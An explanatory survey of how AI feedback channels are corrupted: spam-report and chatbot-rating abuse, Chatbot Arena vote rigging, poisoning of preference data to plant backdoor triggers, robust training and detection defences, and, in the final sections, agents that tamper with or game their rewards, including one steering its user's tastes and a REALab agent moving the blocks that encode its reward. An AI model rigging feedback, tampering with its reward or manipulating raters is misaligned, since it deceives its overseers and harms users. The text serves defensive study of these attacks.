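Suppose p is 5%, tampering leaves a trace 80% of the time, and each of the other three steps follows half the time. Then d is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%, and silence lowers the probability of tampering only from 5% to about 4.5%. If vendors kept independent copies, routinely compared them with what they delivered and had to publish any mismatch, d might rise to 90%, and silence would then lower the probability to about 0.5%.

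## Feedback buttons and public votes

Some feedback channels are open to anyone. Chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, email services let users mark messages as "not spam", and some websites invite the public to vote on which model gave the better answer. A hostile participant can abuse these channels using only actions the site permits, whereas an intruder has to steal a credential to reach a vendor's records.

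Logins and encryption do little to stop someone who votes dishonestly from a genuine account, because the vote passes both checks, just as a paid rater's sabotage would. Logins mainly help against someone who votes many times under different names, and only if new accounts are hard to get.

### False reports to Gmail

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users' reports. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to skew the filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

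This was an attack on training data, because the spammers wanted to shift the filter's learned boundary between good and bad mail. Bursztein doesn't establish how far any attempt succeeded. Success was plausible, since Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had shown in 2008 that an attacker could make another filter, SpamBayes, useless by controlling 1% of its training messages.

Bursztein's main remedy is to limit how much of the training data a small group of users or internet addresses can supply. Suppose 10,000 honest users each send one correct report about a certain kind of message, and 50 hostile accounts each send 1,000 false ones. The false reports outnumber the correct ones five to one. If the filter counts at most ten reports per account, the false total falls from 50,000 to 500, which is less than 5% of all reports counted. The attackers would need more than 1,000 accounts to regain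 a majority.

Many services also use rate limits, which cap how often an account or internet address can act. Bursztein warns that these limits encourage attackers to create fake accounts and take over other people's computers. He calls the industry's use of rate limits a major reason for the busy black market in accounts and addresses.

Two of his other recommendations work even when engineers don't know who sent the bad reports. Engineers can run the new filter alongside the old one on the same mail and look for unexpected differences. They can also refuse to launch a filter that fails on a "golden dataset", a curated collection of attacks and normal messages whose correct classifications are known.

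### How much Tay learned from its users

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. The company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

The evidence that Microsoft's chatbot Tay was a case of data poisoning is weak, though people often cite it as one. Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft seemed to have designed Tay to engage users by repeating their statements. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) blamed a hidden "repeat after me" feature and poor software testing. A chatbot that repeats an offensive sentence on request hasn't necessarily learned anything from it.

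Tay also denied the Holocaust in reply to a direct question, so repetition doesn't explain all of its offensive tweets. In *TayAndYou*, Smerity argues that the original training data was toxic. Many of the tweets that attracted the most attention, including some offensive ones, were almost exact copies of older posts by other people. Smerity thinks it entirely possible that Tay never learned from its conversations at all.

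Hostile users certainly exploited an open channel to Tay. Whether their messages changed the underlying model is unknown. Microsoft's promotional line, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", suggests they could have, but marketing is poor evidence of how a system works.

### One user's ratings and everyone's model

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could change a model for everyone. The attacker could write prompts and rate the responses, but could not write the responses or access the training system. The attacker used prompts that sometimes led the model to make a false or unsafe statement, and upvoted the responses that contained it.

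Most experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, with checks on another, Qwen 2.5-7B. The standard training set had 2,000 rated items, 200 of them from the attacker. The researchers used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) for training, which suits feedback buttons because it needs only a good or bad rating for each response, not a comparison between two.

They then asked the model new questions without the attacker's prompts. Some questions offered a choice between a sound answer and the attacker's version, and others were open-ended.

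| What the attacker promoted | Chose it from two options | Produced it when writing freely |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal as real | 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Before training, the model had chosen the invented animal 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time. Training barely affected its score on a short general-knowledge test, so a company that checked only general ability would have missed the change. For comparison, the researchers put false statements about the animal directly into the training set, as an insider could. The model then chose the falsehood 97% of the time and repeated it in 93% of its open-ended answers.

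The difference between the last two columns matters because people rarely give a chatbot two options to choose from. False facts appeared in free-form answers only after the attacker's share was raised to 5,000 of the 10,000 items, and even then in only 16% of answers. The insecure code is therefore the most worrying result. The model could already write it, so the ratings only had to make it do so more often.

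The effect was also weaker with DPO, at about 11% on the two-option questions and 5% in free answers. This looks much smaller than the KTO results, though Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable.

The set-up resembles a commercial pipeline in one important way, since companies do train on users' ratings, but in other ways it was easier for the attacker. The "ordinary" feedback came from UltraFeedback, the dataset that GPT-4 scored, rather than from real users. The attacker supplied a tenth of the training set, and nothing limited how many ratings one person could contribute. A cap of ten ratings per user would have forced the attacker to use 20 accounts.

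Ordinary feedback may dilute the attack less than one would expect. In the false-news test, the attack still succeeded 73% of the time on two-option questions when 100 bad items were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. The researchers conclude that the number of bad items matters more than their share. But if a company trained on a million ratings, 200 bad ones would be one in 5,000, far more diluted than anything the researchers tested. They also tried their prompts on GPT-5, which produced the attacker's text 43% of the time, but they did not train GPT-5 on the results. The study is therefore good evidence that the weakness exists, but only weak evidence of how easily someone could exploit it in a leading chatbot.

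### Rigging Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts and vote on two models' answers, and the site ranks the models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the votes. Each vote has the form of a preference pair, so a laboratory that trained on the votes would also train on any rigged ones. The ranking itself doesn't train models, but developers have a commercial reason to care about it.

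The site hides the models' names until people have voted, which is meant to stop them from backing a favourite. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that simple software could detect with more than 95% accuracy whether a chosen model had written a response. They also simulated an attack offline, using a copy of about 1.7 million real votes from 477,322 users, and found that roughly a thousand votes could shift the rankings.

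| Move in the simulation | Rigged votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Second place to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth place to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th place to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The site picks models at random, so the one the attacker favours rarely appears, and the attacker has to submit many more prompts than votes. The extra prompts make the attack easier to notice than the votes alone would.

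*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use every vote to promote a model, even when that model isn't in the comparison. This can work because Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another. If model B ranks just above model A, a vote for model C over B lowers B's score and may let A overtake it. In tests on the same public records, which held about 1.7 million historical votes, hundreds of rigged votes could improve a model's rank.

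The two headline figures are not directly comparable. Min and colleagues count every comparison as a vote, so their hundreds of votes correspond to the tens of thousands of prompts in the earlier study, not to its thousand votes. Their larger tests used 20,000 rigged votes, which raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four under the simpler strategy. Those tests assumed that the attacker always knew which models were competing. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the average gain was three to five places. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place, so honest votes provide little protection.

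Both teams simulated their rigged votes offline and warned Chatbot Arena's developers in August and September 2024. At the time of the first study, the developers knew of no attempt to manipulate the site's rankings.

### What the defences cost an attacker

The site already had rate limits, a test for malicious users and bot detection from the internet company Cloudflare. Bot detection checks for signs that software is sending the requests, and may present a puzzle, called a CAPTCHA, that is easier for people than for programs. The developers worked with Huang and colleagues and began adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA.

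The researchers measured defences by how much they would raise the price of an attack:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

N is the number of actions the attacker needs, and m is the number that one account may take. The three costs are for an account, a single action and the software that recognises the favoured model. The brackets round up to a whole number of accounts. With no defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so the total is about $440, nearly all of it for the recognition software.

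Rate limits reduce m. If each account could submit only 50 prompts, moving from second place to first would take 900 accounts. The researchers suggest basing the limit on honest users' behaviour, for example the median, but a median limit would restrict the more active half. Requiring logins makes each account more expensive, although people may vote differently once they are no longer anonymous.

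The largest estimated increase in an attacker's costs comes from ignoring votes on prompts that someone has used before. The researchers assumed that an attacker would have to build new recognition software for every prompt, at about $2.20 each, or $99,000 for 45,000 prompts. If the site required only the 696 prompts that led to votes to be new, the cost would be about $1,500. Both figures may be too high, because Min and colleagues trained software that could identify which of 25 models had answered a prompt it had never seen, with about 79% accuracy.

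Looking for unusual voters has drawbacks too. The first study's test compares a user's choices with those expected from honest users and flags anyone whose pattern would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Applied to all 477,322 users in the records, it would flag about 4,800 honest people. It also works poorly against an attacker whose other votes look normal.

Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted the existing scores. In the strictest version, the site ignored a vote for the weaker model whenever the other had more than a 70% chance of winning. Their attack still raised the model it promoted by about six places. The filter would also distort honest results, because if visitors preferred A to B by 80 to 20, the site would throw away all 20 votes for B.

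An attacker could also pay real people to vote, and no bot detector would catch them. Huang and colleagues therefore aimed to make manipulation expensive rather than to prevent it entirely.

The site is now called Arena and still ranks models with Bradley-Terry scores. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a public model joins the ranking and says that most need more. This keeps early luck from deciding a model's place, but it is a modest barrier to rigging, since a few hundred votes moved models that already had several thousand. These listing rules do not show which of the 2025 security measures remain in force. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which the first study cited for the defences, is now marked as out of date.

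### Genuine ratings with a bad result

In April 2025, ChatGPT became too eager to please, though no attack is known to have caused it. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April, and users found that the model flattered them, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day.

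OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, but they can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

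Adding an accurate signal can make the result worse. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give the candid answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even though every vote is honest and correctly recorded.

Under the narrow definition, this was a badly chosen objective, not channel corruption. Rate limits, CAPTCHAs and logins would not have helped, because real people were casting sincere votes.

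OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The model's results on standard tests looked good, and none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped train the model, so it was likely to share their bias.

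OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. Those measures could also catch some deliberate attacks. An attacker who can influence the ratings used in training may also be able to influence a user trial, but would have more trouble changing the answers to a fixed set of private test questions.

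## How much corrupted feedback changes a model

The effect of false records in a training set depends on which records an attacker changes and what they want the model to do. When Wu reversed 10% of a dataset's labels at random, the reward model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. But other researchers have planted a hidden behaviour in a language model by corrupting only 0.5% of its preference pairs.

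An attacker can add new records, as the hostile user did in *LLM Hypnosis*, or flip labels that honest raters entered, as the dishonest training platform did. When the votes are on the same comparison, a flip has more effect than an added vote because it removes an honest vote as well as adding a false one. If raters prefer A to B by 80 to 20, an attacker needs 60 added votes for B to produce a tie, but only 30 flips. But an attacker who adds records may also be able to write the prompts, and so influence the model on subjects that the existing data doesn't cover.

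The attacker's goal matters at least as much. To make a model worse in general, an attacker has to outweigh all the honest pairs. Much of the research instead concerns backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular word. Honest pairs almost never contain the trigger, so they do little to counteract the corrupted ones.

### Hidden triggers in RLHF

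*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studied an attacker who works as a rater. The attacker writes harmful prompts that include a secret trigger and votes for the more harmful of the two responses, aiming for a model that behaves safely until someone uses the trigger. Rando and Tramèr simulated this with the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 and about 42,500 response pairs from a public Anthropic dataset, in which raters had picked the less harmful response.

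The reward model was easy to corrupt. The smaller version originally scored the safer response higher in 73% of test pairs. After the researchers corrupted 0.5% of the data, or 212 pairs, that figure fell to 42.5% when the trigger was present. Without the trigger it stayed at about 74%, so an engineer who tested the reward model on ordinary prompts would not have noticed the corruption.

The language model was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared in the finished models only when about 5% of the pairs (more than 2,000) were bad, and the larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one. One likely reason is that the attacker can't write the model's answers during reinforcement learning, so if the model rarely produces a harmful answer, the corrupted reward model has little to reward. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF resists poisoning because it already has to work despite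 honest disagreement among raters.

A backdoor limited to one harmful topic needed only 3%, but it had little effect on other topics. The set-up also favoured the attacker, since nobody checked the labels and the researchers used the same prompts to train both models. Even so, the researchers thought 5% might be impractical. A single rater would rarely supply 5% of a large dataset, though a vendor's administrator could change that much.

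### Random and chosen flips

An attacker can do far more damage with the same number of flipped labels by choosing them well. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset to make a 7-billion-parameter model write longer answers. Companies often charge by length, so longer answers could cost users more. In one version, they picked pairs at random from those where raters had preferred the shorter response. In the other, they picked the pairs that should affect length most and safety least.

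| Labels flipped | Average answer length, in tokens (word fragments) | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | – | 7.4% |
| 5%, picked at random from suitable pairs | 74 | 57% | 13.7% |
| 5%, chosen for effect | 86 | 73% | 9.9% |

The chosen flips lengthened the answers more and harmed safety less, which would also make them harder to notice. The reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer response fell by only about one percentage point.

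Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, found a sharper contrast between random and targeted label flips in reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, which they trained on about 102,000 pairs. The smaller model started with a safety score of 92 out of 100, and flipping 5% of the labels at random left it at 93. Flipping the 0.5% of pairs that seemed most useful for learning safety cut the score to 83, and flipping 5% chosen this way cut it to 72. The model's score on general chat stayed close to 90 throughout. The researchers tested only reward models, and Rando and Tramèr's results are a good reason not to assume that a language model would be affected as much.

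DPO has no separate reward model for an attack to get past. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each on the same Anthropic data that Rando and Tramèr had used. They planted a trigger and asked GPT-4 to rate the harmfulness of the resulting answers from 1 to 5. For Llama 2, the results depended heavily on how they chose the pairs to poison and how many times the model went through the data.

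| Pairs corrupted | Random, 2 passes | Chosen, 2 passes | Random, 5 passes | Chosen, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |

After five passes, 212 well-chosen pairs did as much harm as about 1,700 random ones. The often-quoted figure of 0.5% comes from this result. The same pairs had almost no effect after two passes. Without a trigger, the researchers had to flip about 25% of the labels, even when they chose them carefully, and they called this impractical.

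Pathmanathan and colleagues chose the pairs by training a model on the clean data and using it to rank them. An ordinary rater couldn't do that, because raters don't see the whole dataset. An insider at the vendor or laboratory might, but would need a model similar to the target, because the top-ranked pairs differed widely among the three models. Only 22% of Mistral's were also top-ranked for Gemma, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

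### Differences between models

Most of these studies used one or two model families, so their percentages are hard to generalise. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the same attacks on 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one test, they altered 3% of the pairs so that the preferred response to a prompt with a trigger mentioned a particular brand or political subject. They then trained each model with DPO and measured how much more often it mentioned that brand or subject.

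The increase, averaged over four subjects, ranged from less than 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. Model size was a poor predictor of the increase, which averaged 67 points for Llama-2-7B and only 12 for Llama-2-13B. The increase could also vary widely between subjects for the same model. Llama-2-7B mentioned one subject 96 points more often and another only 4 points more often. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost exactly like clean ones. The effect could also spread to triggers that were not in the poisoned data, so a laboratory that found and blocked one trigger might not remove the behaviour.

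How successful an attack appears also depends on how researchers measure it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the pairs in a DPO dataset favoured responses with unsolicited criticism of a certain subject. The trained models assigned the attacker's preferred responses a higher probability than the alternatives, but they wrote such responses less reliably, much like the models Hillel and colleagues trained on user ratings.

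### How many records an attacker needs

Theorists have tried to calculate the size of an attack instead of measuring it. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, considered an attacker who adds pairs to a clean dataset and wants the model's behaviour as a whole to end up close to a chosen target. For DPO, they proved that the attacker must add at least

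2⌈(λ/2ξ)(d − √ε)²⌉ − N

pairs. N is the number of clean pairs, d is the distance between the target model's parameters and the starting model's, and ε is how far the result may fall from the target. λ sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point, ξ is a constant of about 0.278, and the brackets round up.

If λ is 1, d is 20 and ε is negligible, the first term is 1,438. With 1,000 clean pairs in the dataset, the attacker must add at least 438 pairs. With 2,000, the formula gives a negative number, which sets no useful minimum. So this result doesn't prove that a large clean dataset forces an attacker to add a lot of data.

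Nika and colleagues also proved upper limits, which are numbers of added pairs that would be enough to mislead a model. These do grow with the clean dataset, so misleading a model with added data may take a large poisoned set. But a smaller attack might also succeed, so later work goes too far when it sometimes treats these limits as numbers an attacker *must* add.

In May 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai published the corresponding theory for label flips in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. They studied log-linear models, which score each response with a weighted sum of fixed features. During training, each preference pair contributes to the gradient, which determines how the weights change. If v is the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected responses, and p is the probability the model gives to the recorded order, the pair contributes −β(1 − p)v. Flipping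 the label changes this contribution to βpv. The difference is βv, which doesn't depend on p, so flipping a pair's label shifts the gradient by the same amount at any point in training.

For training to settle on the attacker's target, the flips have to cancel the clean data's pull away from it. Because the features are scaled so that v has a length of at most 2, one flip can cancel at most 2β. If the pull has size G, the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips, which is 200 when β is 0.1 and G is 40. G adds up the pulls of all the clean pairs, so more honest data that contradicts the target generally makes G larger.

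Even 200 flips might not be enough, because an attacker who can only flip labels has to work with the comparisons already in the dataset. If no combination of them adds up to the required shift, no number of flips will reach the target exactly. Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack with a certain number of flips can succeed. Finding the smallest set of flips that succeeds is computationally hard in general, but their two methods can find it under certain conditions. Their experiments used synthetic data and features from a public dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, so they test the mathematics more than the behavior of full-sized chatbots.

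### Why the answers differ

The theory and the experiments mostly concern attackers with different goals. Nika and colleagues' attacker wants to control the model's behaviour as a whole, and must outweigh any clean pairs that conflict with that aim. A backdoor attacker wants to change the behaviour only when a trigger appears. The May study's G can be much smaller for such an attack because few clean pairs conflict with it. This is probably the main reason Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to corrupt 0.5% of the data with a trigger and 25% without one.

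The two groups also seem to disagree about DPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues found DPO much easier to poison than RLHF, while Nika and colleagues proved that DPO becomes less vulnerable relative to RLHF as the target gets further from the starting model. The proof covers log-linear models and an attacker who knows everything about the training. Pathmanathan and colleagues' comparison relies on a separate study by Rando and Tramèr. It also relies on choosing pairs carefully, which hardly helped when Rando and Tramèr tried it on reward models. Neither result shows that one method is safer in general.

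In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They found that about 250 could plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The backdoor made a model write gibberish when its input contained a trigger.

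That result concerned the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text and an attacker's document gives it the exact words to imitate. A preference pair only indicates which of two responses is better, and in RLHF that information reaches the language model through a reward model. Producing gibberish is also a much simpler behaviour than giving harmful answers to new questions. So the result doesn't show that 250 corrupted preference pairs would have the same effect as 250 documents.

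Studies of preference data disagree about whether the share or the number of corrupted pairs matters more. Rando and Tramèr corrupted 3% of the pairs and ran reinforcement learning twice through the data, so the model was trained on more bad prompts than it would be in one pass at 5%. The backdoor was still weaker than at 5%, which they took as a sign that the share matters more. Hillel and colleagues concluded the opposite from their experiments with user ratings. Training on the same prompts twice isn't equivalent to training on twice as many, so neither study settles the question. A better test would keep the number of bad pairs fixed while making the clean dataset 20 times larger.

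### Correcting for random errors

A laboratory that expects some labels to be wrong can adjust its training to allow for them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed a correction for DPO in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). Let L be the ordinary DPO loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, and e the proportion of labels that have been flipped. The corrected loss for each pair is

[(1 − e) L(recorded order) − e L(reversed order)] / (1 − 2e)

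If e is 0.1, the corrected loss is 1.125 times the loss for the recorded order minus 0.125 times the loss for the reversed order. Suppose the model gives the true order a probability of 0.8. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.223, if the label is right, and −ln 0.2, or 1.609, if it is flipped. The corrected losses are 0.050 and 1.783. When nine labels in ten are right, the corrected losses average 0.9 × 0.050 + 0.1 × 1.783, or 0.223, which equals the ordinary loss on clean data. Without the correction, the average would be 0.362.

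The correction doesn't identify which labels are wrong. It works on average, and only if the flip rate is 10% for every kind of pair. The 80-to-20 example shows what happens when it isn't. If a share q of the recorded votes favours A, the correction estimates the true share as (q − e)/(1 − 2e), where e is the flip rate.

| What happened to the 100 votes | Recorded split | Split after correction with e = 0.1 | Fitted gap (true gap 1.39) |
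|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random flips | 74 to 26 | 80 to 20 | 1.39 |
| Ten flips, all against A | 70 to 30 | 75 to 25 | 1.10 |
| No flips | 80 to 20 | 87.5 to 12.5 | 1.95 |
| Every vote flipped | 20 to 80 | 12.5 to 87.5 | −1.95 |

The correction fully repairs random flips but only partly repairs targeted ones. The last two rows show a more worrying case, in which an attacker flips every label on a subject that makes up 10% of the data and leaves everything else alone. The overall flip rate is 10%, just as the laboratory assumed, but the correction exaggerates the honest preferences on the other subjects and strengthens the false preference on the attacker's subject. To avoid this, the laboratory would have to estimate e separately for each subject, which would require labels it already trusts.

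### Defending against chosen flips

In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai followed their May study with *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, which presents a defence that doesn't assume errors are random. Like the May study, it uses the fact that flipping a label shifts the gradient by βv. The flip changes the direction of v but not its length, so a laboratory can work out how much damage flipping each pair's label could do, even if it doesn't know whether anyone has flipped it.

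The laboratory sets K, the largest number of flips it wants to withstand. The simpler version, Trim-K, removes the K pairs where a flip would matter most and trains on the rest. Another version keeps every pair but gives less weight to the high-impact ones. Neither version involves identifying which pairs were flipped.

Yang and colleagues proved that for any set of up to K flips, the gradient under Trim-K differs from the clean gradient by no more than

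B + Kδ/(N − K)

Here N is the number of pairs and δ is the largest impact among the pairs that remain. B is the error from discarding data, which would exist even without an attack. They also showed that, under some further assumptions, the trained model stays within a fixed distance of the clean one, however long training runs.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, of which 100 have an impact of 0.2 and the rest 0.05. Without any defence, 100 flips could shift the average gradient by up to 100 × 0.2/10,000, or 0.0020. If the laboratory trims the top 100, any flips that survive can shift it by at most 100 × 0.05/9,900, or about 0.0005. But Yang and colleagues' general formula for the largest possible B adds 0.0025, so the guaranteed limit on the total shift is 0.0030, which is higher than without trimming. The same is true whatever the impacts are. Trimming helps only when B is well below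 its maximum, which happens when the model would learn roughly the same things from the removed pairs as from the ones that stay.

The researchers tested the method on three public preference datasets, against several kinds of attack and with K set too high or too low. Hard trimming helped most when the attacker concentrated on high-impact pairs. Most of the work again used log-linear models, with only preliminary tests on small nonlinear ones, so it isn't yet clear how well the defence would protect a large language model.

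The choice of K depends partly on channel security. If the rating system stops any one person from entering more than 500 pairs, setting K to 500 covers one dishonest rater. A database administrator who can edit every pair has no such limit, and a K large enough to cover that person would leave nothing to train on.

Some laboratories collect feedback while the model is still learning. Yang, Lyu and colleagues, in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, examined an attacker who intercepts and changes people's comparisons before they reach the learning algorithm. Their defence also assumes a limit on how many answers the attacker can change, and raises the algorithm's reward estimates by an amount based on that limit. This encourages the algorithm to keep trying options that false feedback may have made look bad. They proved that the defence works against any attacker who stays within the limit,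 and supported the proof with simulations.

### Finding the corrupted pairs

Finding and deleting the bad pairs would be simpler, but three methods for doing this worked poorly when Pathmanathan and colleagues tried them on their poisoned preference data. The methods come from image recognition research, where most such methods look for training examples that are unusual in some respect.

One detection method relies on bad examples standing apart in the model's internal representation of the data, but in the language models they didn't, even when the backdoor was working well. Another method clusters examples by their effect on the gradient. The clusters made up mostly of bad pairs contained only one to five examples each, so removing them would have had almost no effect.

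The third method removes the examples with the highest loss, on the theory that a model has trouble learning false labels. Removing the top 10% missed most of the bad pairs. Removing low-loss examples instead worked better against the most damaging attack, catching about 60% of its pairs, perhaps because the model had learned the hidden rule so well. But this approach failed against the other two kinds of attack tested, including random selection.

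Even a filter that catches 60% of bad pairs may leave enough to plant a backdoor. If 5% of 42,500 pairs are bad, the filter misses 850 of the 2,125 bad pairs. That is four times the 212 that were enough to plant a backdoor in the same study, although the pairs it misses may be less harmful than average. If the filter removes 10% of the dataset to catch the other 1,275, it also deletes nearly 3,000 good pairs.

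Shi and colleagues instead examined the reward model's internal activity. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break this activity down into 16,384 features, many of which a person can interpret. They used GPT-4o to help pick out 32 features related to safety, such as one that responds to harmful or discriminatory content. They then scored each preference pair by how much more strongly the preferred response showed the safe features than the rejected one did. A low score suggests that the label may be wrong.

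Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the 1-billion-parameter reward model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2, and the 3-billion-parameter model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing more of the data gave smaller gains. The improvements are modest, and they come from an ordinary dataset with its usual mistakes. The researchers didn't add flipped labels and then check how many the method found.

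It could plausibly find them, because flipping a pair reverses the sign of its score, so the pairs that do the most damage to safety when flipped would fall to the bottom of the ranking. But this assumes the laboratory has a reward model trained on clean data, and a model trained on the poisoned set might score the pairs differently. The 32 features also concern only safety, so an attacker who wanted longer answers or more mentions of a brand might leave them unchanged.

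## Models that corrupt their own feedback

Like insiders and outside attackers, the model in training might corrupt the feedback channel. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so a model that happens to raise its score by interfering with the scoring will tend to do it again, whether or not it understands why this works.

### Tampering with a reward and exploiting a bad one

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2021) describes two main ways an agent can tamper with the process that produces its reward. The first is to change its reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a score. Some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. The second is to give the reward function false information.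 In one hypothetical case, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving.

An agent may also influence the people who train it. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, describe a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. The assistant could raise its ratings by getting the user addicted to games, because the user's wishes would then be easier to predict and satisfy.

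Gaming a reward differs from tampering with it because the agent exploits a badly designed rule and leaves the feedback process unchanged. In one case, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. The scoring software ran as its designers had written it. Gaming and tampering can still look similar. A cleaning robot that gets a point for each piece of dirt it picks up could empty its bag and pick up the same dirt again, which is gaming. If it gets points when its camera shows a clean floor, it could tape a photograph of a clean floor over the lens, which is tampering with an input.

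An assistant that raises its ratings by changing its user's tastes tampers with its reward but doesn't corrupt the feedback channel, because the user means the ratings and the system records them correctly.

### A shower that reports a perfect score

The 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues turned the problem into a mathematical model, the corrupt-reward Markov decision process. The world consists of states, and the agent's actions move it from one state to another. Each state s has a true reward r(s), between 0 and 1, which measures what the designers want. A corruption function C determines the reward that the agent observes:

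observed reward in s = C_s(r(s))

In most states, C_s leaves the number alone. In the shower that short-circuits a household robot's sensor, C_s turns every true reward into 1.

No learner can do well in both the original world and its mirror, where the true reward is 1 − r wherever the original has r. An agent that earns 90 over 100 steps in one world earns 10 in the other. Designers can avoid this result by guaranteeing that the rewards observed in certain states are correct and that at most q of the other states are corrupt.

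Those guarantees are not enough for an ordinary learner. Everitt and colleagues constructed environments with at most two corrupt states in which such an agent loses an average of 1 − 1/n per step out of a possible reward of 1, where n is the number of states without a guarantee. With ten such states, the loss is 0.9. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can do just as badly. Both agents learn about a state's reward only while they are in that state, so they never get evidence against a false report.

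Suppose the robot can be in the kitchen, the hall or the shower, and at most one of these rooms corrupts the reports the robot receives there.

| Room the report is about | True reward | Report received in the kitchen | Report received in the hall | Report received in the shower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Hall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary agent observes a reward of 0.9 in the kitchen, 0.5 in the hall and 1 in the shower. It settles in the shower, where over 100 steps its observed reward totals 100 and its true reward totals 0. If the agent can also receive reports about rooms it isn't in, two of the three reports about the shower give the reward there as 0. Since only one room can be corrupt, the majority must be right.

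Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn the true rewards if, for every state, it can get a report from a state guaranteed to be uncorrupted or from more than 2q states. They call this decoupled feedback. A person in another building who judges recordings of the robot could provide something similar. But the proof assumes that corruption depends on where the robot receives a report. A robot that could edit the recordings would break that assumption, and so would a supervisor who was wrong about showers every time.

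A cruder safeguard is to have the agent pick at random among the states with high observed rewards instead of settling in the one with the highest. If 100 states have high observed rewards and two of those rewards are false, the agent picks a corrupt state 2% of the time. This works only when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

### Blocks that hold the reward

Ordinary simulations can't show tampering, because the reward reaches the agent through a connection that nothing in the simulated world can affect. Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind removed that connection in REALab, a three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples and reads its reward from the distance between two blocks. The supervisor's software sets the reward by moving a block, but the agent can move the blocks too. Moving one block changes the next reward, and moving the other changes every reward after that.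 A separate score that the agent can't see or change measures how well it does the real task.

An agent that learned from ordinary rewards went straight to the blocks, carried them to new places and ignored the apples.

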